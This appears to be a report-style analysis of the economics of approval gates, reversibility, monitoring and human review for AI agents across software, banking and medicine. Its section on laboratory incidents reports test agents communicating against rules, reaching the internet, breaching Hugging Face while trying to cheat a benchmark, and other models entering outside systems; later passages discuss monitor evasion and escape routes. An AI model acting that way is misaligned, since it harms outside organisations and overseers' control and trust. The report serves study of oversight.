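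Companies can also change which tasks are reversible. In AI planning, an action is traditionally considered reversible if further actions can restore the starting state. *POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree and attaches a cost to each action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's own information, which software can always roll back, and its effects on the outside world, which may be only partly reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes classes of reversibility for agents' actions.

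A sandbox avoids the problem by confining the agent's actions to an isolated environment, like the test databases that Replit separated from live ones. According to Anthropic, sandboxes are safe but take a lot of maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent for live systems that may isolate a suspicious email or end a login session on its own, but needs a person's permission to wipe data or destroy a credential. Before it acts, it tries each step on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, to check that it won't, for example, cut off a server that everything else depends on. It also writes a script that an analyst can run with one click to reverse the step.

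Jobs with many steps need a way to undo several actions together. A saga, a database technique from 1987, gives each step a compensating step and runs these in reverse order if the job fails. If the kettle shop's agent paid a refund, corrected the stock and emailed the customer, the saga would send a correction, change the stock back and try to reclaim the money, which would still depend on the customer. *POLAR* describes SagaLLM, a system in which a language model writes the compensating steps in advance, so those steps need checking as well. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's information and its working environment to the same earlier point, but keeps a memory of the failed attempt for the agent to use when it tries again.

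Delaying settlement, the point at which money finally moves, may help most with payments. In the break-even example, an approval gate on $50,000 payments prevented an average of $20 of losses per payment and cost $1.50. Suppose the company holds every payment for a day, and a nightly comparison with its purchase orders stops 95% of mistaken payments. The average loss per mistake falls to $2,500, and the gate prevents only $1 of losses per payment, so the company would save money by dropping it. This assumes that suppliers don't mind waiting and that the reviewer would catch the same share of the remaining mistakes.

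Backups work the same way for data, as long as the agent can't delete them. They recover only what the company had saved, so if a shop backs up its database at midnight and an agent deletes the database at four in the afternoon, the shop loses 16 hours of orders.

Few tools exist yet for undoing agents' work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. Reversing an effect outside the system, such as a payment or a deletion, was rarer still. Some effects will stay irreversible whatever engineers build. A company can restore a deleted customer list from a backup, but if its agent has emailed the list to a stranger, the company can only ask the stranger to delete it.

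## Does customers' caution limit how AI developers use agents themselves?

AI developers do a lot of the work that companies tend to hand over to agents first. Their researchers write code and run experiments, and software can check much of both. Developers also face less outside pressure than a shop or a bank. An agent that a researcher uses to repair a training run has no outside buyer who could refuse it for lack of an audit trail, and no bank examiner asks to see its tests. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a system before it is sold or put into service.

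Developers also gain more from autonomy, because faster research brings a better model to market sooner. Suppose approval gates delay a new model by a week, and the model would bring in an extra $50 million a week. The gates are worth keeping only if they prevent more than $50 million of losses, and the developer has a commercial reason to count only the losses it bears.

### How much agents do inside the laboratories

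Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on their own use of agents. They collected the figures themselves, and in several cases used their own models for the grading.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

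In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that, by mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure counts running time, so eight hours of failed work add as much to it as eight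 hours of successful work.

People at OpenAI and Anthropic still choose the goals. OpenAI says that its staff set research priorities and decide which systems to scale up or release. It also says that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic's staff often let Claude choose the method. The agents' goals are therefore much more tightly bounded than their methods.

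Checking agents' work is becoming the slow step. An OpenAI researcher with 3.1 agent-workdays a day has about 25 hours of agent activity to supervise. If each hour took six minutes to review, the researcher would spend two and a half hours a day reviewing, and at ten agent-workdays, the full eight-hour day. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck and cites Amdahl's law, which Gwern also cited in predicting that people would drop out of such processes.

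Anthropic has responded by having Claude review every proposed change before it can enter the codebase. Anthropic estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Those bugs had got past its engineers, so the estimate is a good argument for adding an automated reviewer, but it doesn't show how many bugs would get through if the engineers stopped reviewing.

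### When developers' agents broke out of their limits

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several unreleased and existing models could attack software. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, and most were not supposed to communicate with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they communicated anyway, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

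The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but believed the grading was stricter than it was. The agents attacked another company, but this did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had a warning in late May, when one internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. In early July, heavy agent activity took down an internal service, but the people who dealt with the outage did not know about the agents' communications or did not grasp their importance. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests. A security alert finally led to an investigation on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI could later reconstruct events in detail from its records,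 but nobody had put them together in time, and an audit trail helps only afterwards unless somebody reads it while the system is running.

The agents inside OpenAI were also less restricted than the ones it sold. OpenAI says it used weaker safeguards in these tests to find out what the models could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that, based on later testing, the safeguards in the company's products at the time would have prevented the breach. That is OpenAI's judgement of its own products. Testing dangerous abilities means relaxing some controls, but the gap was wider than the tests required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered all training runs in which models used tools.

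Other developers had similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Meta also said its models had hacked real systems in testing, according to Axios. When Anthropic filed to go public later in 2026, it reported that four of its models had entered other organisations' systems. In one case, a model gained administrator access, changed settings and read a person's private information, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its agents after reviewing past activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

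### What caused the pauses

OpenAI then stopped or delayed work several times. Most of the affected training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

| When, in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or delayed | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | Failures during limited internal use |
| Late July to early August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
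| From 7 August | Much of the work on its next model, Astra | Internal tests and expert assessments of Astra's hacking ability |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The breach and the evidence about Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet |
| Late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

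The last row relies on a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, and the others rely on OpenAI's own account. In every row the cause was an incident or a test inside the company. The first row is the closest to what a cautious deployer would do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that staff using the model met kinds of failure that the company's earlier tests had missed, so it withdrew access and built new tests from those failures. OpenAI was both developer and deployer here, and it had the same reasons for caution as a customer would, although no customers were involved.

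Governments had at most an indirect part in these decisions. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the Astra delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Associated Press linked the September pause to the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, which would have given the company another reason to act quickly. But OpenAI attributes that pause to the research model's access to the internet.

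The role of staff is harder to judge. On 28 July an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) cites a count of 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI had restricted its research systems before the letter appeared, so the letter cannot have started the pauses. It may have made them easier to prolong, since some of those asking for a slowdown could order one.

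OpenAI does not mention customers or insurers among the causes of the pauses. Customers had little reason to complain, because the breach did not affect their data or the products they used. Work on products for customers continued during the two-week pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for corporate security teams, criticises OpenAI's monitoring and asks which standards the industry should adopt. Such questions might eventually lead to new contract terms, but these would come too late to have caused the pauses.

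These accounts come from OpenAI, which has an interest in looking responsible. It would gain little by announcing that a large customer had threatened to leave, so its silence is only weak evidence that none did. Anthropic sells to much the same businesses but at first reacted very differently. In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of the month it had disclosed a narrower halt, covering external hacking tests and some higher-risk training. Customers' caution can't easily explain the initial difference.

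Competition better explains Anthropic's reluctance. In February it dropped a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced its controls. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that one laboratory stopping alone mostly changes who is in the lead. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

### What the pauses changed

OpenAI moved most of the computing freed by the restrictions on Astra to other models. In the week after 7 August, computing for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that computing power will flow to other research whenever new controls block one use of it. Restricting one dangerous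 model may therefore do little to slow a developer's research as a whole.

The new controls did make OpenAI's agents more bounded. OpenAI now isolates risky work more strictly, limits internet access, and monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The agents can therefore work without prior approval until something looks wrong.

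OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. At that rate, the median researcher's $600 of daily agent use would need another $120 of monitoring. OpenAI is paying for this control without any outside buyer asking for it, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that costly errors push companies towards limits. However, it began paying for monitoring across this wider range of work only after a public breach. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, and OpenAI also had to accept delays to its research. Hugging Face had its own costs, which OpenAI would not have counted when deciding beforehand how much monitoring to buy.

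The September incident happened after OpenAI had adopted the new controls. Before resuming training 11 days later, it set teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, and fixed the ones they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a much weaker assurance than saying there was no route.

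Some of these controls then reached customers. If the monitor stops Astra's task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may have to review the action before Astra continues. If a company is using Astra through its own software, the task simply stops. A control that OpenAI developed partly in response to its own agents can therefore require customers to approve actions, even if they would rather not.

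### How outside caution could reach the laboratory

Customers influence developers most directly through revenue. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $2.7 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). One agreement for computing power will cost it about $3.1 billion a month once the supplier delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that customers mostly pay for what they use, whereas many of these costs are fixed. If customers used 10% less, Anthropic would lose about $270 million a month in revenue at its first-half average, while its computing bill would barely change.

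That gives customers considerable power, but only over things they notice. A bank will notice if Claude deletes its records or if a competitor's model does the same job better, but it won't normally learn that an agent exceeded its permissions in a training run. Fixed costs also make delaying a model more expensive. So revenue probably makes developers careful with their products while they hurry their research.

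An incident in the laboratory can still damage a developer's reputation, but competitors share the damage. Anthropic warned investors that an accident involving any leading AI model could harm the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If an accident cost five developers $1 billion each in lost sales, the one that caused it would bear only a fifth of the total, so it would have too little reason to pay for prevention, even ignoring harm to outsiders.

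Contracts could also cover how developers use agents themselves if buyers asked for it. A bank could require its supplier to report any incident in which a model acted outside its limits, including in tests, and to let an auditor examine how the supplier supervises its own agents. The terms lawyers suggested after the OCC's framework cover changes to the service a bank buys. Extending them to research systems the bank never uses would be a much bigger request, and one customer would have little leverage if every leading supplier refused. The companies that supply Anthropic's computing power, such as Amazon and Google, could apply more pressure, but they also compete with Anthropic, which might make it reluctant to show them how its laboratory works.

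Selling shares to the public requires more disclosure. Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including the possibility that AI-assisted research will outrun the company's ability to evaluate new models. American law lets investors sue over important facts that a company misstated or left out of such a filing. Long warnings therefore protect the company, but they don't oblige it to limit anything. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that the AI's abilities could outpace safety. Investors who buy the shares on those terms accept the risk in return for a share of the profits. The filing did disclose the four models' intrusions, and a listed company has to keep telling its shareholders about serious risks.

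Insurers have less influence over a developer's own use of agents than over an ordinary deployer's. Anthropic warned in the same filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and a developer that can't buy enough cover has little to lose by failing an insurer's inspection. Directors' and officers' insurance may give insurers more influence, because it protects managers whom shareholders sue personally. Shareholders would probably sue if a breach by an internal agent made the share price collapse, so an insurer would have reason to ask beforehand who supervises the agents. An exclusion like W. R. Berkley's would leave directors without that cover, which might make them even more careful. But this pressure depends on shareholders losing money, and a breach that harms only another company may not affect the share price.

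The White House accord of 29 September is aimed at the developers' own operations. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Its effect will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and what happens when they object.

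In a smaller pilot earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards in its products, but the reviewers had not verified this when they published their findings in October. Unlike bank examiners, they could not make the company prove that it had fixed the faults they found.

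Law could supply that power. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for amendments that would require developers to monitor their leading models during training and evaluation. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want this, because it already pays for such monitoring and a rival that doesn't can spend the money on research. A legal requirement would impose the cost on every developer it covers, including any whose customers have never asked what its agents do internally.

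## What could weaken the demand for bounded AI?

Commercial demand for monitoring agents usually ends when monitoring costs more than it saves, though a law can still oblige a developer to do it. An approval gate pays for itself only while the losses it prevents (*p* × *d* × *L*) exceed the cost of review (*c*). It can stop paying for itself if *p*, *d* or *L* falls, or if *c* rises.

### Errors become rarer

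If the refund agent and the payments agent from the earlier example (with error rates of 2% and 0.05%) both halved their error rates every year, the refund gate would stop paying for itself after about 13 months and the payments gate after nearly four years. Halving every year may be optimistic, since Rabanser and colleagues found only a small improvement in overall reliability over 24 months of model releases.

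A company may also give a better agent bigger jobs. If the payments agent makes mistakes a tenth as often but handles payments ten times as large, its gate prevents as much loss as before.

Rare errors are harder for reviewers to catch. Someone who checks 30 refunds an hour for an agent with a 0.5% error rate sees a mistake about once in seven hours. At the payments agent's error rate, it would be once in 67 hours, almost two working weeks. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the better the machine is, the less prepared its supervisor is when it fails. So when *p* falls, *d* tends to fall too.

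### Reviewers catch less

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of approval fatigue. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

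Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was about to make an automated check the default. The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer guarding a company's database. But the company's figures from ordinary use are consistent with the result. Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, though most of those requests are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to think about larger and rarer decisions.

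A tired reviewer can still be worth the wages. Suppose the reviewer of $200 refunds spends 12 seconds on each instead of two minutes, and catches 13.6% of errors instead of 80%. Each review then costs 15 cents, and review breaks even at an error rate of about 0.55%, compared with 0.94% for careful review. But with an agent that makes errors on 2% of refunds, the tired reviewer saves about 39 cents per refund after costs, while careful review saves $1.70.

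People outside the software industry did better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action accepted 40% of the excessive ones. Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group's blocking rate for excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions referred back to them.

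Nobody in Yan's study had real money at stake, and some of the people who wrote rules joined after random assignment had ended. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. The excessive action people accepted most often, at 88%, was phoning the airport to confirm the flight. Still, these participants blocked about 60% of the excessive actions, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. They saw only 18 requests, in plain language, which suggests that *d* depends a good deal on how many requests people get and how clear they are.

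*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. Anthropic's catch rates give a rough idea of the effect. If a session produces 200 requests, one of them dangerous, and the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5% after that, the reviewer has an 8% chance of catching the dangerous one. If software showed the reviewer only the 20 requests it rated riskiest, and these included the dangerous one nine times in ten, the chance would rise to about 15%.

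Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. There is no matching count of sessions in which the same settings did no harm.

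Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Their August position paper presents no new data, but draws on earlier research to argue that people who delegate work lose practice, pay less attention and accept fluent explanations too easily. If developers then train models on users' approvals, the models may learn to write plans that tired people will approve. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports experiments that support part of this argument. People who had come to rely on an AI's direct answers became worse at spotting even obvious errors.

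Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. Their remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI and planted errors. These raise *c* but could be worth it. Suppose *d* has fallen to 0.4, so that the $1.50 refund review breaks even at an error rate of 1.9%. If the remedies took a tenth of reviewers' time and restored *d* to 0.8, the review would break even at about 1%. Nobody has yet shown that the remedies would restore *d*, and Mitchell and colleagues admit that users may dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance on AI.

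### How developers supervise agents in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published in June, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits before the agent started, agreed a plan with it and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it work. When they reviewed, they took four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
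- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

The last shortcut is probably the most dangerous, because it gives the agent the most freedom where the reviewer is least able to catch mistakes. One developer released a feature written in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and said they "looked legit".

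Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most participants had generous budgets for AI. The participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easy to skip monitoring. Passi also co-wrote the position paper, so the two works are not independent.

A larger study had partly different results. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of those surveyed, 69.2% said they stayed involved while the agent worked, interrupting or redirecting it when necessary. Agents may have taken on longer jobs by then, or people may describe themselves as more attentive than they are.

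Of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrator access. If these answers are accurate, people become careless about routine approvals first and keep firmer limits on the most harmful actions. Those limits roughly match the break-even formula, but the survey can't show whether people keep to them late in a long session.

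### Review becomes the bottleneck

When agents write code quickly, finished work waits for reviewers, and the cost of that delay is part of *c*. If an engineer at $90 an hour takes 20 minutes to review a change, the review costs $30. If the change would be worth $100 a day once released and also waits two days in a queue, the total cost is $230, and the error rate at which the gate breaks even rises nearly eightfold.

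*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double within a year the number of code changes they merged. They came close after ten months. Each reviewer then handled about twice as many changes, and automated review covered more changes than human review. The remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

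The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, and fixes after release did not become more common. Human reviewers may have been catching little that automated review missed, or the new faults may take longer to appear, like the rounding error in the invoices. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so He and colleagues regard its productivity gains as an upper bound for the industry.

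Code review has come under similar pressure at other companies. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but review time rose by 91% and bugs by 9%. If Faros counted changes and bugs in the same way, bugs per change fell, although each change was also much larger.

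People also seem to be reviewing code less closely in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people were typically about eight percentage points less likely to review changes with signs of AI use. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of change, though this could also mean the code was cleaner. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction to agents at StrongDM, a security software company: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

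### Software approves in place of the user

Commercial coding tools increasingly let a second model decide whether an agent may proceed. Before a risky action, this model checks whether the action fits the user's request and what harm it could do. If the model allows the action, the user sees no approval prompt. If it blocks the action, it usually gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. The tool asks the user only when that fails, which in Claude Code means after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

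Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, but kept it opt-in for large companies until their administrators had reviewed the change. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems.

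Cursor, a rival coding tool, has made a similar feature the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the company in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that its reviewing model blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Some large customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked. These are the vendor's own figures. The 4% covers only actions that other rules haven't already settled, so it isn't directly comparable with the 40%. Low interruption rates show that users can work undisturbed, but they don't show how many harmful actions get through.

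In a test with 1,053 people, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human review to the check would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. Even at 15 cents a review and $200 a mistake, human review would pay for itself only if more than 13% of the agent's actions were dangerous. Anthropic no longer charges most subscribers for the computing that the check uses, so an individual developer is comparing the cost of a person's time with a check that is close to free.

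The evidence is weaker than it looks for a company deciding about its own systems. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks designed to get past the check, which missed 12% of them before improvements and 7% afterwards. A dangerous command that fools a widely used model may also get through everywhere that model is used, whereas a tired employee who misses one lets it through in only one office.

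Automated approval leaves the agent partly bounded, because software still blocks some of its actions. It could therefore reduce demand for human approval more than demand for limits in general. A developer who only wants fewer accidents may be better off with automated approval, but a lender that must show an examiner that a person with real authority could intervene still needs that person.

### Losses move, and less cautious firms compete

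Contracts, weak liability and badly priced insurance can leave a deployer with only part of *L*, as earlier sections described. A company can also ask the customer to approve the action. If the kettle shop's agent shows a customer the bank account it is about to pay and the customer taps "confirm", the shop has shifted the work of review, and perhaps the blame, to the customer. In Yan's study, ordinary people who had to approve every action let through two in five of those that went beyond the request, so many customers would confirm actions they shouldn't. A court might not let the shop rely on that confirmation, but few customers would find out.

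Firms that bear less of the loss from AI errors can in principle take business from cautious ones. How much they can take depends on how much of the price goes to human review. A bank that spends $375,000 reviewing 50,000 loan applications, and approves 70% of them, pays about $11 per loan. On a $20,000 loan, a rival that skips the review can barely lower its price, though it could still win customers by answering in a minute instead of two days. For Doctronic's $4 prescription renewals, by contrast, a doctor's review could cost more than the whole fee, so a rival that pays for one can hardly compete on price.

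The mortgage market gives some evidence that customers move to lenders with lighter regulatory duties. Greg Buchak and colleagues estimated in 2018 that lenders other than banks had nearly doubled their share of new American mortgages between 2007 and 2015, and that heavier regulation of banks explained about 60% of that growth. But this happened before language models and had much to do with capital requirements. There is no well-known case yet of a bank or hospital losing customers to a rival because the rival's AI needed fewer approvals.

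Foreign rivals threaten cautious software firms more than cautious banks. A company can buy code written anywhere, but a lender generally needs a local licence. The EU's AI Act also covers foreign providers that sell into the EU. Start-ups have a more lasting advantage than foreign rivals because they can grow quickly while they have little to lose, but that advantage shrinks as they acquire assets worth suing for and large customers who ask about controls.

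Consumer tools may put more pressure on a cautious company from inside. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted automated approval because repeated approval requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. The automated check probably gave Gusto more control than it had before. The Gusto account comes from Anthropic, which chose the customers it describes.

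### What would strengthen the demand

One very large insured loss could lead insurers to require stricter controls on AI, as ransomware did in cyber insurance, and some companies would keep approval gates to stay insured. But insurers might prefer to cap payouts instead, and the effect could fade once they competed for customers again.

If many insurers excluded AI losses, *L* would rise. A company whose insurer stopped covering those losses at renewal would bear the full loss from each mistake, like the uninsured wholesaler, and might bring back a reviewer.

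A court ruling could strengthen or weaken the demand for bounded AI. A judge might hold a company negligent even though an employee had approved the action, because the log showed that approvals took twelve seconds each. A token reviewer would then no longer offer much protection, and companies would have to pay for real review or stop pretending to do it. A judge could also decide that a careful company should have used an automated check. In 1932 an American appeal court held that two tugboats were unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them. A lawyer could make the same argument against a company that relied on tired people when software caught six times as many dangerous commands.

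Attackers could also raise the value of careful review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. A successful attack would increase *p* and *L*, but would also show that ordinary approval requests offer little protection. Companies would probably respond by asking people to approve fewer actions and giving them better evidence.

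### How long the pressure might last in four sectors

| Sector | Gates likely to go first | Gates likely to last | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Approval of individual commands, already disappearing in 2026 | Changes to live systems, perhaps for a few more years | Tests and version history make many errors cheap to find and undo |
| Customer service | Routine answers and small refunds, within a year or two | Large payments and some refusals | Most mistakes cost the company little, and many customers never complain |
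| Banking | Small payments and data entry | Large transfers and loan refusals, probably into the 2030s | One mistake can cost millions, and lenders must give reasons for refusals |
| Medicine | Repeat prescriptions and narrow screening tests | Treatment of seriously ill patients, probably longer than in banking | Harm can be permanent, experts often disagree, and the law reserves many decisions for professionals |

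The estimate for software is based partly on records of what companies have done. The other three are much less certain because they are based on the size of the losses and the rules in force.

Customer service could keep its gates longer than the table suggests if courts made small claims easier, because *L* would then include losses that customers now absorb. Banks would have much less reason to use a reviewer for large payments if settlement were delayed so that the payments could be reversed, but some payments can't wait. Rules on credit refusals already apply, even though the EU has delayed the AI Act's own duties.

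Gates in medicine depend more on law than on price, so they could last for decades or end quickly. Utah needed only a pilot program to let software renew prescriptions, but a serious injury there could lead other states to keep requiring a doctor. Choosing a drug for a seriously ill patient is harder to hand over to software because the patient may die before anyone can tell whether the choice was wrong. Even if the law allowed it, a hospital would struggle to measure *p* well enough to know that removing the doctor was safe.
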